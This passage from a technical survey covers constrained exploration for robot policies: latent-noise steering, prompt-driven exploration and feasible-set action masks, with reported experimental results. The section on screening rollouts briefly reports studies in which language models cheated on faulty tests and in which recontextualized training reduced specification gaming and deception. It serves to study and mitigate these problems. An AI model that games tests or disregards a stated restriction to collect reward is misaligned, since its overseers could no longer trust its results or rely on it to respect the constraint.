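DSRL-NA trains its latent critic only on fresh draws from the normal distribution, so the critic's estimates for latents outside the region those draws cover are extrapolations. The latent policy moves towards the highest estimates, and if one of these extrapolations is too high, nothing in the critic's training corrects it. DSRL-SAC is partly protected because its critic learns from the latents the robot used.

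*Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (Im, Kolobov and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "norm explosion" for when the latent policy keeps lengthening its latents to get higher value. The paper also shows, in a small example, that a latent critic can estimate values fairly well and still point the policy in the wrong direction near the edges of the data.

Simsir and Oguz (2026) observed such drift on HalfCheetah in *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, the paper that introduced LP-DS. A latent there has 24 coordinates, six motor commands for each of four steps, and ordinarily a length of about 5. They let latents grow to a length of 100. Averaged over three seeds, DSRL's latents grew and its performance fell, while LP-DS kept its latents small under the same cap. This shows what can happen without an effective limit, but it doesn't test DSRL as published, which limits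 each coordinate to 1.5 on this task and so the length to about 7.3. The growth also may not have caused the decline, since an unstable critic could have caused both.

### How far a decoder can be pushed

In *LoRN*, Liu, Anwar and colleagues (2026) tested decoders more directly. They multiplied ordinary noise by a constant, without any learning, and measured how often the frozen policy still succeeded. Cosmos3-Edge, which predicts video and actions together, failed when its video noise was scaled up or down by more than 5%. DreamZero-14B, which also predicts both together, worked with noise scaled by 0.1 to 1.2 but failed at 1.5. Tolerance to scaling therefore has to be measured for each decoder.

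They also trained latent policies that added shifts of increasing size to the noise, and compared them with policies that kept the noise's length steady. The tests covered seven tasks, using pi-0 and a small diffusion policy, with five seeds per setting. At 1.15 times the usual length, the added shift did no harm. At 1.5 times (a length of 60 for pi-0, as in the example above), it did no harm on five tasks but lowered performance by 26 and 27 percentage points on the other two. At 2.3 times, every steered policy did worse than the unsteered one. So a latent 35 standard deviations out may or may not decode badly.

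The pattern of the noise matters too. When Liu and colleagues gave pi-0 repeated noise of exactly the usual length, before any learning, its success rate fell from 29% to 4% on one task and from 71% to 24% on another. With unrepeated noise of the same length, it succeeded 29% and 69% of the time. DSRL, which repeats its noise, still reached 98% to 99% on both tasks after training, so reinforcement learning can evidently find unusual latents that decode to useful actions. The evidence that those actions are good then comes from the reward rather than from the latents' resemblance to the training noise.

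### Losing variety inside the distribution

A latent policy can also stay within the demonstrated behaviour but lose part of it. Simsir and Oguz built a task with four equally rewarding goals at the corners of a square. They trained a diffusion policy on a million examples of moving towards the nearest goal, then froze it. The frozen policy reached all four goals, but DSRL, with each latent coordinate limited to 1.5, quickly settled on one.

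Heading for only one corner did not reduce the reward, and the demonstrations include that behaviour, so a check on the support would not detect a problem. The lack of variety matters if someone later blocks that route, or if the developer needs varied rollouts to continue learning.

In LP-DS, $\delta$ limits how far the method may alter the latents. With $\delta$ at 0.01 and 0.05, LP-DS still reached several goals, but at 0.1 it too settled on one goal. Simsir and Oguz use 0.35 on most of their benchmarks, so the usual setting may not preserve variety. On an obstacle course with several possible routes, LP-DS at 0.3 also narrowed the range of routes taken, though DSRL again narrowed it more.

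### A learned shift with a budget

LP-DS draws an ordinary latent $\varepsilon$ and adds a learned shift:

$$w = \varepsilon + \Delta_\theta(s,\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

With a shift of zero, the robot behaves exactly like the base policy. Training looks for shifts that the latent critic $Q_W$ rates highly, subject to $\mathbb{E}\lVert\Delta_\theta\rVert^2 \le \delta$. To enforce this limit, the algorithm maximises the average of

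$$Q_W(s,w) - \alpha\left(\lVert\Delta_\theta(s,\varepsilon)\rVert^2 - \delta\right)$$

and adjusts the multiplier $\alpha$ much as C-PGPE adjusts its own: upwards when the average squared shift exceeds $\delta$ and otherwise downwards, though never below zero.

If the shift depends only on the state, the latent is normally distributed with mean $\Delta$ and unit variance, and its KL divergence from the standard normal is $\tfrac12\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$. A limit of 0.35 therefore keeps the average divergence to 0.175. If the shift also depends on $\varepsilon$, the formula is only approximate. For example, shrinking every latent by the same small fraction produces about twice the divergence that the formula gives.

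Even a divergence as small as 0.18 can matter for safety. Suppose that 2.3% of ordinary latents decode to a command above the limit of the motor in the first section. A shift with a squared length of 0.35 has a length of 0.59, so in the worst direction it raises the probability of a violation to $\Phi(-2+0.59) \approx 8\%$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is more than triple the original rate, although the latents still look ordinary.

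Because the limit applies to an average, single shifts can be much larger. If the shift is zero in 99 states and has a squared size of 35 in the hundredth, the average squared size is exactly 0.35. That one shift has a length of 5.9, which is enough to make a violation almost certain in that state. The multiplier also adjusts only after shifts have become too large, and it may never bring them back within the limit. Zhou and colleagues noted in 2020 that an earlier method used a multiplier to keep its policy close to recorded data, but the policy almost never met the constraint in practice.

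Anyone who uses the setting should also check which quantity it limits. In the formula above, 0.35 applies to the whole shift, but according to Liu and colleagues, the released code applies it to the average squared shift per coordinate. For HalfCheetah's 24 coordinates, that allows a total squared shift of 8.4 and a divergence of 4.2. For all 1,600 of pi-0's coordinates, it allows a total of 560 and a divergence of 280. Latents shifted that far have a typical length of 46, which is about ten standard deviations out in squared length.

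### Does the budget improve results?

Simsir and Oguz compared LP-DS with DSRL and three methods for fine-tuning diffusion policies, on ten simulated tasks with six seeds each. LP-DS did best on most of the tasks. On Walker2D, its return was about 5,000, compared with 4,000 for the next best method. On a task where a robot hand turns a pen, removing the multiplier made learning unstable and lowered the success rate. Removing only the hard cap on latents did little harm, and removing both did the most.

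They also trained LP-DS in simulation and tested it on a physical robot arm. The arm moved a cube successfully in 33 of 40 trials, up from 18, and hung up a mug in 17 of 20, up from 11. The mug improvement could be due to chance ($p \approx 0.08$). These trials did not include DSRL, so they are evidence that steering helps but not that the budget does.

Liu and colleagues' comparison, with five seeds per task, was less favourable to LP-DS. On all seven pi-0 tasks, LP-DS scored 2 to 29 points below DSRL. With pi-0.5, it scored 40% against DSRL's 50% on loading a dishwasher, but 19% against 3% on packing a container, where the unsteered policy scored 13%. Liu and colleagues had to adapt LP-DS to both of these larger policies themselves, and they were promoting a rival method. When they ran the released code on small diffusion policies, LP-DS beat DSRL by one or two points on two tasks and trailed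 by less than half a point on the third. A budget on the shift seems to help small policies somewhat, but its benefit for large ones is unproven.

### Comparing ways to limit latents

Clipping is the simplest limit and holds at every step, but it limits each coordinate separately, so the range it allows matches ordinary noise less well as the number of coordinates grows. A trust region, such as LP-DS's budget, applies to the whole latent, but only on average. *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* (2026) uses a related penalty with PPO to keep latents near the region where the decoder is reliable.

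Fixing the length of the latents avoids both problems but leaves others. Im and colleagues train their decoder on latents of length $\sqrt{d}$ and rescale every latent the policy chooses to the same length. This prevents norm explosion, but a latent of the right length can still be repetitive.

LoRN, Liu and colleagues' method, mixes ordinary noise with a direction $u$ of length 1 that the latent policy chooses:

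$$w = \sqrt{1-k^2}\,\varepsilon + k\sqrt{d}\,u, \qquad 0 \le k \le 1.$$

The latent's expected squared length is $(1-k^2)d + k^2 d = d$ for any steering strength $k$. To steer Cosmos3-Edge's 506,880 video coordinates, the policy chooses 32 numbers, and a fixed random projection spreads them over the latent. Success on one task rose from 26% to 58%. An LP-DS-style budget kept the length nearly right but was too tight to be useful, leaving success at 21% to 25%. Adding a strong shift without reducing the noise left the latent too loosely constrained, and success fell to zero.

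*Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies* uses a latent policy that controls only a few directions, so most of the latent stays typical of what the decoder was trained on. If a policy controlled 32 of 1,600 directions, with a limit of 1.5 on each, it could raise the latent's typical length only from 40 to about 40.5. In a small trial with a humanoid robot, the method raised success at placing a screwdriver from 2 to 6 out of 10 attempts.

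An invertible decoder, such as a normalizing flow, gives each action exactly one latent. Wagenmaker and colleagues note that steering such a decoder loses no expressiveness, though these models have performed poorly in robotics. That expressiveness is a drawback for staying inside constraints, because forbidden actions have latents too. However, a developer can run the decoder backwards from a proposed action to see how unusual its latent is. A limit on latents is still necessary, but invertibility makes it easier to interpret.

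### What limits on latents cannot repair

If 5% of the demonstrations in some state are unsafe, a perfect decoder turns about 5% of ordinary latents into unsafe actions, and each of those latents would pass every test in the table. Steering can then make those unsafe actions more frequent, as in the motor example.

Limits on latents also don't keep the robot in states where the decoder has demonstrations to imitate, because small changes accumulate over a rollout. A divergence of 0.175 per decision adds up to 17.5 over 100 decisions. In the worst case, an event that happens in 1 of 10,000 ordinary rollouts could then happen in 99% of the changed ones. Simsir and Oguz themselves call for safety checks and monitoring before deployment. Checks on predicted trajectories, which a later section describes, address this problem more directly.

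Limiting the latents also cannot supply a skill that the base policy lacks, though a very low starting success rate need not mean that the skill is missing. Pi-0 succeeded in 0.4% of attempts at one simulated task with a bowl, and DSRL raised this to 94%. Another base policy, GR00T N1.7, failed all 20 physical trials on two tasks but succeeded in 19% and 4% of simulated ones. Steering raised its results on the robot to 6 and 4 successes out of 10. Pi-0.5, however, never managed to pass a cube between two arms in 120 simulated and 10 physical episodes. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 50 demonstrations, which gave 3 successes out of 10 on the robot, and steering then raised this to 8.

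### What to monitor

Before training, it is worth scaling the base policy's noise up and down in simulation to find the range of lengths that its decoder tolerates. During training, these quantities are the most informative:

- The length of each latent divided by $\sqrt{d}$, including the shortest and longest in each batch. Values well below 1 can be as harmful as values above it.
- The largest single coordinate, and the correlation between the steps of an action chunk. These reveal unusual latents of ordinary length.
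- For LP-DS, the mean and maximum squared shift, and the multiplier. A multiplier that keeps rising means that the policy is still over its budget.
- The gap between the latent critic's estimate and the action critic's estimate for the decoded action, at the latents the policy actually chooses. A growing gap suggests that the latent policy is exploiting extrapolation errors.
- The share of rollouts that take each route or reach each goal, since a success rate can't reveal a loss of variety.
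- The distance from each visited state to the nearest demonstrated state, which no statistic of the latents captures.
- Violations of the constraint itself, counted by step and by rollout, separately from task failures.

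## Changing the prompt instead of the action

A developer can't tell what a latent does without decoding it. Many newer robot policies, like language models, take instructions in ordinary language, so a system can explore by changing the wording.

A prompt $p$ changes the policy's distribution over actions to $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, p)$. Keeping one prompt for a whole rollout pushes every action towards the same behaviour, which separate random actions almost never do. Suppose a robot must choose a door over a mug at 20 successive decisions, with a 10% chance of doing so each time. Action noise alone would get it to the door in one of $10^{20}$ rollouts. A prompt that raised the chance to 90% per decision would get it there in 12% of them. Parameter noise pushes just as consistently, but in a random direction.

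Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) argued in *Learning with Latent Language* that most random actions or weights produce nonsense, while a sentence usually describes something worth doing. Their agent looked for treasure buried at a fixed distance from some landmark. It first learned to follow human descriptions on 250 tasks. On a new task, it wrote 100 descriptions of its own, divided 1,000 trials among them, and fine-tuned the policy with the best one. Its reward stayed low while it tested the descriptions and rose quickly afterwards.

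### Searching for prompts, then training

Jiang and colleagues apply this idea to pretrained robot policies in Prompt Driven Exploration, or PDE.

1. The policy attempts each task under its normal prompt.
2. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, looks at frames from the rollouts. It summarises in a sentence what the robot did under each prompt, then writes five new prompts that address the failures.
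3. The policy tries each new prompt ten times with its weights frozen. Prompts with at least one success join a pool, and the others stay on record as failures. Steps 2 and 3 run ten times.
4. PPO trains the policy on rollouts that use either the normal prompt or a random one from the pool.

The weights stay frozen during the search because a prompt could otherwise seem to improve just because the policy had.

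In step 4, the share of rollouts that use the normal prompt is twice that prompt's recent success rate, kept between 5% and 100%. If the normal prompt works 10% of the time, 20% of rollouts use it, and once it works at least 50% of the time, all of them do. Training shifts to the normal prompt because that is the one users will give. On one group of ten tasks, a policy trained only on the best prompt for each task succeeded 65% of the time under those prompts but 40% under the normal ones. A policy trained on PDE's mixture succeeded 64% of the time under the normal prompts. The update also has to compare likelihoods across two prompts, which a later section explains.

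The clearest example is a simulated task with the normal prompt "close the microwave". The starting policy, a version of pi-0.5 fine-tuned on limited demonstrations, picked up a mug, carried it towards the microwave and stalled. It had learned a similar-looking task, putting a mug in the microwave. When the prompt was "push on the microwave door until it shuts", the same frozen policy pushed the door and sometimes closed it. Within 84 rollouts, each of three separate searches found 9 to 12 prompts that worked at least once, including the ungrammatical "do not close the cabinet close microwave". PPO then learned from these early successes and reached a nearly perfect success rate in training. With action noise alone, the success rate rose later and levelled off lower.

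A prompt needs only one success in ten tries to join the pool, so it can easily pass by luck. If a task succeeds 1.3% of the time whatever the wording, each prompt has a 12% chance of passing, and about 6 of 50 useless prompts would be kept. But the search clearly does better than chance. On one group of ten tasks, PDE's prompts succeeded 29.2% of the time, compared with 6.8% for random paraphrases written without seeing any rollouts.

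### Comparing prompts with noise and other rewards

Jiang and colleagues compared exploration methods on 120 simulated tasks, made by changing the objects, positions or goals of familiar tasks. Each method trained for 15 million steps per group of ten tasks. For PDE, finding prompts took another 60,000 steps (0.4% more), ten calls to the vision-language model and about half an hour on top of 72 hours.

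Two of the alternatives change the reward instead of the noise. Random Network Distillation adds a bonus for unfamiliar observations, and Robometer is a trained model that rewards partial progress. The table gives success rates in percent under the normal prompt. A task counts as hard if the starting policy succeeded less than 10% of the time, and as easy if it succeeded at least 80% of the time.

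| Method | Hard (47 tasks) | Medium (35) | Easy (38) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.3 | 45.1 | 94.3 | 43.5 |
| Action noise | 13.3 | 78.2 | 96.0 | 58.4 |
| Learned action noise with a bonus for randomness | 17.2 | 81.1 | 95.4 | 60.6 |
| Parameter noise, scale 0.01 | 13.0 | 77.5 | 96.1 | 58.2 |
| Parameter noise, scale 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 18.4 | 6.8 |
| Random Network Distillation | 10.5 | 77.5 | 90.9 | 55.5 |
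| Robometer | 13.3 | 77.4 | 95.8 | 58.1 |
| PDE | 19.5 | 85.2 | 97.5 | 63.3 |

PDE had the best result in every column and matched the final performance of action noise with 6 to 9 million fewer steps. Most of the improvement came from training, since the discovered prompts alone only raised the frozen policy's success rate on hard tasks from 1.3% to 6.4%.

The size of the advantage is uncertain because a few tasks account for much of it. When the starting policy was GR00T, another generalist policy, it never completed 49 of the tasks. PDE and action noise both scored zero on 35 of these. PDE reached at least 80% on five tasks where action noise scored zero, but action noise reached 92% and 56% on two where PDE scored zero. Another training run could therefore change the gap noticeably. With pi-0, the two methods were almost level on hard tasks, at 12.7% and 12.2%.

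The test of parameter noise is also weak because it covers only two scales, one that performed like action noise and one that wrecked the policy. Plappert and colleagues' adaptive rule is designed to find a suitable scale between such extremes. On two tasks where action noise never succeeded, parameter noise began with success rates of 33% and 47%, which fell to zero during training. Perturbing the weights evidently produced useful behaviour there, but PPO did not preserve it.

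### Physical robots, code and mathematics

Jiang and colleagues also trained a robot arm on three tasks, with 128 training rollouts and 20 test rollouts per task.

| Task | Before training | Action noise | PDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a container on the bottom rack | 20% | 15% | 60% |
| Open a drawer and put tape inside | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| Put a container in a bowl | 10% | 15% | 30% |

In total, PDE succeeded in 27 of 60 tests and action noise in 12, a difference unlikely to be due to chance ($p \approx 0.006$). Only the rack task shows a convincing difference on its own. Jiang and colleagues don't report separately how many robot trials the prompt search took. With the simulation's settings it would take 500 per task, so on a physical robot the search could take more trials than the training.

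On language models, PDE sped up early learning but did not improve the final result. After four batches of training on programming problems, a model trained with PDE solved 54.6% of held-out problems, compared with 41.3% without it. The two models performed equally well at about the eighth batch, and the model without PDE finished ahead. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the model trained with PDE scored 48.9% after the first of three rounds, compared with 45.8% without it, and both ended at 53.3%. The mathematics test used the same problems for training and evaluation.

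### Robots that ignore the instruction

A prompt can select a behaviour only if the policy responds to it. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Encoded but Not in Control* by changing the instruction to name another object within the robot's reach. In simulation, four policies still went for the original object in 87% to 98% of trials, and for the newly named one in at most 13%. Pi-0.5 and GR00T behaved similarly on physical robots.

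The likely cause is that training data often pair each scene with one task, so a policy can work out what to do from the picture. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of attempts at 24 tasks, against 47.8% for one trained with them. Pairing each scene with one task would also explain why a robot told to close a microwave reaches for a mug.

A prompt's wording affects these policies, but not reliably in the way its meaning suggests. When the researchers replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, pi-0.5's success rate fell from 98% to 12% on one set of tasks but only from 92% to 79% on another. PDE therefore has to test each prompt's effect instead of inferring it from the words.

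### Other ways to vary the prompt

Some long tasks need different prompts at different stages. *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets a vision-language model change the instruction during a rollout by naming the next step. From 500 states in which a robot policy had stalled, 97% of attempts to continue under the original instruction made no progress. Naming the right next step made the robot 4.6 times as likely to complete it, an increase of 10.5 percentage points. Rewording the original instruction hardly helped, and when the model named a wrong step, the robot was less likely to complete the whole task than under the original instruction.

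Tao and colleagues then kept the successful rollouts, relabelled them with the original instruction and fine-tuned the policy on them. Without coaching, the policy's success on 18 long tasks rose from 47.4% to 59.3%. Training it on its own uncoached successes raised the figure to 51.9%. Coaching the original policy at test time instead lowered success to 41.9%, because the coach also redirected episodes that would have succeeded.

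*PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains language models using GRPO with a mix of 13 to 35 prompt templates. Some ask for step-by-step reasoning, others for a check of the answer. All answers in a group share a template, so their scores remain comparable. At selected checkpoints, a model with 1.5 billion weights averaged 45.2% on mathematics benchmarks, against 42.6% with ordinary GRPO, and a slightly larger model averaged 56.2%, against 48.7%. Templates that required a particular format came with a reward for following it, which could be as large as the reward for a correct answer. Without these rewards, the models did not follow the templates and training still collapsed early.

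Two other methods change what the model receives without rewriting the instruction. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) adds noise to the model's internal encoding of the prompt for half of each GRPO group. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) appends earlier attempts to the prompt so that new ones will differ.

### Prompts as a constraint

While the weights are frozen, a prompt can only bring out behaviour the policy already has. This limits the available skills but offers little protection against harmful actions, because a policy that can push a door shut can also push a glass off a table. Unlike latents, prompts also have no standard distribution to compare a new one with.

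Even this limit holds only until PPO starts to change the weights. PPO also samples actions at random throughout training, so PDE adds prompt variation on top of action noise. The action noise can still push a command past its limit.

Another problem is that PDE rewards a rollout for completing the original task, regardless of the prompt's meaning. This lets PDE use odd prompts that happen to work. But if the prompt is "close the microwave without touching the mug" and the robot knocks the mug over while closing the door, the rollout still earns the full reward, so PPO makes the robot more likely to disregard that restriction. Lu and colleagues' experience with templates suggests rewarding compliance with the prompt as well as success at the task.

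Jiang and colleagues did not count violations in their PDE experiments. An episode counted as a success if the robot completed the task at any point, regardless of what it hit on the way. In one example, the vision-language model detected a collision during the drawer task and added an instruction to move higher, and the new motion avoided the collision. A prompt can therefore help a robot stay within a constraint, but one example isn't enough to tell how often this works.

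### Screening prompts and rollouts

The easiest safeguard is to read each prompt before the robot tries it. This would catch "slam the door", but harmless wording is weak evidence of harmless behaviour, because policies often don't follow the prompt.

Counting violations in simulation is more informative. PDE already runs ten rollouts per prompt, so the developer would mainly need to add a program that detects violations. But ten clean rollouts are too few for a strict limit, because the violation rate could still be up to 26% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean rollouts. The developer would also have to repeat the test as training changes the policy.

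A developer can also screen the rollouts. *Steering RL Training*, which compares remedies for cheating in reinforcement learning, distinguishes between excluding flagged rollouts from the update and penalizing them. Excluding them stops the update from reinforcing violations, while penalizing them also makes violations less likely. Both happen after the robot has broken the limit, so neither can enforce a hard constraint during training.

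Screening by outcome can fail even when the detector makes no mistakes. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), GPT-4o-mini wrote code under a prompt that encouraged it to cheat on faulty tests. The researchers kept only the honest solutions and fine-tuned the model on them with the encouragement removed from the prompt. It then cheated more often on new problems than it had before training. Half of the honest answers included reasoning about the test cases, and the researchers believe training reinforced this focus. Two models that cheated often at the start improved, but less than when the prompt stayed the same.

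This is relevant to PDE because it also collects rollouts under one prompt and trains the policy to behave the same way under another. The direction of the prompt change matters. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) did the opposite, generating answers under stricter prompts than they used for training. This reduced cheating and deception even when the reward was flawed. When the reward was reliable, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, with a deception rate of 6.0% compared with 4.4%.

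Both experiments used language models, and the effect may be weaker in robot policies that don't write out their reasoning. Still, it is sensible to make exploratory prompts at least as strict as the normal one. "Push the microwave door gently and keep clear of the mug" is a better prompt than "push the door as hard as you can", even if both close the door.

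## Mapping every sampled action into the feasible set

Screening prompts and rollouts finds many violations only after they happen. A developer who knows the feasible set can prevent them by mapping the policy's actions into that set before they reach the motor. Clipping to 1.0 in the first section is an example of such a map.

Clipping can also stop the policy from learning. Suppose training has pushed the motor's mean command up to 1.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Clipping then changes 99.9% of the commands to 1.0. These commands all have the same effect, so the data contain almost no information about whether 0.9 would have been better. Most of the newer maps are designed to keep every action feasible without losing this information.

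### One sample and four maps

Suppose two motors share a power supply. Their commands, $a_1$ and $a_2$, each lie between −1 and 1, but only pairs with $|a_1| + |a_2| \le 1$ are allowed. The possible actions fill a square, and the allowed ones fill a diamond inside it. The policy samples (0.8, 0.4), which is outside the diamond because 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2.

Projection executes the nearest allowed action,

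$$g(s,u) = \arg\min_{a \in \mathcal{F}(s)} \lVert a - u \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal{F}(s)$ is the feasible set. Here it lowers both commands by 0.1, to (0.7, 0.3). It leaves allowed actions alone. The nearest point is always unique if the set is convex, meaning that a straight line between two allowed actions contains only allowed actions. For most sets, a program has to solve a small optimization problem to find this point. For a simple range such as the motor's, projection is the same as clipping.

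Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, present three alternatives for convex sets. Their ray mask shrinks the whole square onto the diamond along straight lines from the diamond's centre $c$:

$$g(s,u) = c + \frac{\lambda_{\mathcal{F}}(u)}{\lambda_{\mathcal{A}}(u)}\,(u - c).$$

Here $\lambda_{\mathcal{F}}$ and $\lambda_{\mathcal{A}}$ are the distances from the centre to the edges of the diamond and the square, in the direction of $u$. The line from the centre through (0.8, 0.4) leaves the diamond at (0.67, 0.33) and the square at (1, 0.5), so $\lambda_{\mathcal{F}}/\lambda_{\mathcal{A}}$ is 2/3 and (0.8, 0.4) maps to about (0.53, 0.27).

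The ray mask also moves actions that were already allowed. For example, it turns (0.4, 0.2) into (0.27, 0.13), so to execute (0.4, 0.2) the policy has to output (0.6, 0.3). Commands to a single motor don't change, but equal commands to both shrink by half, so the same noise reaches half as far in that direction. Computing the mask requires the set's centre and the distance to its boundary, which can mean solving an optimization problem for every action.

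The generator mask applies to zonotopes, which are sets of the form $c + G\beta$, where every entry of $\beta$ lies between −1 and 1. The policy outputs $\beta$, and the map is a single matrix multiplication. The diamond is a zonotope with

$$c = 0, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The policy's two numbers now describe movement along the diamond's edges instead of commands to individual motors, and the output (0.8, 0.4) becomes the action (0.6, 0.2). Many convex sets are not zonotopes. With three motors, the same power limit gives a shape with triangular faces, which no zonotope has, so a developer would have to use a smaller zonotope inside it and lose some allowed actions. The number of columns in $G$ must also stay the same in every state, because it sets the size of the policy's output.

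Truncation changes the distribution instead of the sample, by setting the policy's probability density to zero outside the feasible set and scaling up the rest. The policy therefore never draws (0.8, 0.4). The simplest way to sample from the truncated density is to redraw until an action is allowed, but that can take very long. If the policy's mean is (0.8, 0.4) and each command has a standard deviation of 0.05, only about 0.2% of draws are allowed, so one action takes over 400 draws on average. Stolz and colleagues instead start from an allowed point, pick a random direction, and draw a new point from the truncated density along that line. They repeat this $N^3$ times for $N$ action components, or 216 times for six joints.

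| Map | Result for (0.8, 0.4) | Result for (0.4, 0.2), already allowed | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | (0.7, 0.3) | Unchanged | Finding the nearest allowed point |
| Ray mask | (0.53, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.13) | A centre and distances to the boundary |
| Generator mask | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.1) | A zonotope |
| Truncation | Never drawn | Unchanged | Sampling from the truncated distribution |

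The ray and generator masks guarantee an allowed action only if their input lies within its limits, here −1 to 1. A normal distribution can produce draws outside this range. For example, the ray mask maps a raw draw of (1.5, 0.3) to (1.25, 0.25), which breaks the power limit. An implementation therefore has to clip the draw or squash it smoothly into the range before applying the mask.

### How projection removes the learning signal

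The samples (0.75, 0.35), (0.8, 0.4), (0.9, 0.5) and (1.0, 0.6) all project to (0.7, 0.3), because they lie on one line perpendicular to the diamond's edge. They have the same effect on the motors and earn the same reward, so this is another case of aliasing. If the best allowed action is (0.5, 0.1), moving the policy's mean from (0.9, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.4) brings it closer to that action, but the reward barely changes.

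The policy can still learn to move along the edge, since (0.8, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.3) project to different points. Projection removes only the information about moving towards or away from the edge. At a corner it can remove the information about moving in any direction, since every raw action close to (1.3, 0.1), for example, projects to (1, 0).

The ray mask avoids this aliasing because each allowed action comes from exactly one raw action in the square. Clipping the raw draws first would bring some of it back. The generator mask is also one-to-one in the diamond example, but when $G$ has more columns than the action has components, many outputs produce the same action.

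### Masks in four control tasks

Stolz and colleagues trained PPO with each mask on four simulated tasks, using ten random seeds per setting. In the first, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. In the next two, it had to keep a four-rotor drone stable, first in a simplified two-dimensional model and then in three dimensions. For these three tasks, they calculated the allowed actions from the system's dynamics (a later section explains how). The fourth task was Walker2D with a fixed limit on the combined output of its six joints.

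They compared the masks with ordinary PPO and with replacement, which swaps each forbidden action for a random allowed one. The table gives the average return after training and, in the last column, the training time for Walker2D.

| Method | Obstacle | 2D drone | 3D drone | Walker2D | Hours, Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed share of actions | 70% | 28% | 25% | about 8% | – |
| Ordinary PPO | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 | 0.35 |
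| Replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 | 0.88 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 | 0.96 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 | 0.56 |
| Truncation | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | – | about 60 |

All the masks did better than ordinary PPO. But replacement did as well as the masks on the drones, so the evidence that masks improve learning comes mainly from the other two tasks. The experiments did not include projection.

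Ordinary PPO did so badly on Walker2D partly because any violation ended the episode, and more than 92% of possible actions violated the limit. When Stolz and colleagues let episodes continue after violations, PPO reached an average return of 2,178, with only 0.05% of its actions within the limit. The ray mask's average was slightly lower, at 1,942, but the standard deviations were 1,238 for PPO and 993 for the mask, so respecting the limit may not have reduced the return.

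Neither the ray mask nor the generator mask was always better. On Walker2D, the generator mask used 36 columns to approximate a round set, so the policy had to choose 36 numbers to control six joints, which probably slowed its learning. In preliminary runs with 12 columns and a smaller set, the generator mask did better than the ray mask. Stolz and colleagues recommend the generator mask when the set is a zonotope and the policy is normally distributed, and the ray mask otherwise.

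Truncation made training on Walker2D about 170 times slower than ordinary PPO, so its running time was estimated and the experiment was not completed. For the other masks, most of the extra time went into calculating the feasible set. On the obstacle task, that calculation made training with the generator mask 15 times slower than ordinary PPO, although the mask itself needs little computation.

### Projection as part of the policy or the environment

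A developer who uses projection has to decide whether to give the learning algorithm the sampled action or the projected one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares the two options.

The first approach treats projection as part of the environment, so the algorithm stores the raw action (0.8, 0.4) and needs no changes. But the critic then has to estimate values for forbidden actions, and all actions that project to the same point should get the same value. A perfect critic would therefore give the policy no reason to move back towards the edge of the feasible set.

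In the second, projection counts as part of the policy. The algorithm stores the corrected action (0.7, 0.3), and the critic learns only about allowed actions. To update the policy, the algorithm multiplies the critic's gradient by the derivative of the projection. For the diamond's upper right edge, this derivative is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the critic's gradient is (−1, −1), both commands should fall by the same amount. But $J$ multiplied by this gradient is zero, so the policy doesn't change.

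The two options have the same best achievable return. For some algorithms they also produce identical updates. Markgraf and colleagues prove this for Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), which draws actions at random and has a critic that estimates the value of states, not of actions.

The choice does matter for TD3, which trains a deterministic policy using a critic that scores actions. A real critic is never perfectly flat, and its errors can still push the policy in a useful direction. When projection is part of the policy, the zero in the projection's derivative is exact, however accurate the critic is. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected this option to suffer more, and found that it usually did.

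They also tested remedies based on the squared distance between the raw and the corrected action. With projection in the environment, they subtracted a multiple of this distance from the reward. With projection in the policy, they either added it to the policy's training loss or trained a second critic to predict future corrections. The added loss term can push a raw action only to the edge of the feasible set, while the second critic can push it further inside. The table gives mean returns for TD3, using the best of four weights for each remedy and the better of the two remedies in the last column.

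| Task | In the environment | With a penalty | In the policy | With a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Energy management | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, projection in the policy did clearly worse than projection in the environment on three of the four tasks. Adding a remedy let it match or outperform projection in the environment. The comparison somewhat favours the last column, which reports the best of eight settings per task, while the penalty had only four. Returns varied widely between runs. Differentiating through the projection made training 3 to 12 times slower.

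The penalty changes the policy's training objective, so its weight must be chosen carefully. On the drone, a weight of 2.0 cut corrections per episode from 194 to 46 and improved the return. On the pendulum, the same weight eliminated corrections but lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. In the navigation task, the best route runs close to obstacles, where corrections are hard to avoid. With A2C on this task, a weight of 1.0 lowered the return from −19.5 to −50.2 and raised corrections per episode from 57 to 100.

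Putting projection in the environment is therefore the sensible first choice, because it adds little overhead, works with any algorithm, and gives the same guarantee. The number of corrections is worth logging during training, because a policy that needs one at almost every step depends on the projection to behave well and may be learning little about better actions.

### Limits on how fast a joint may move

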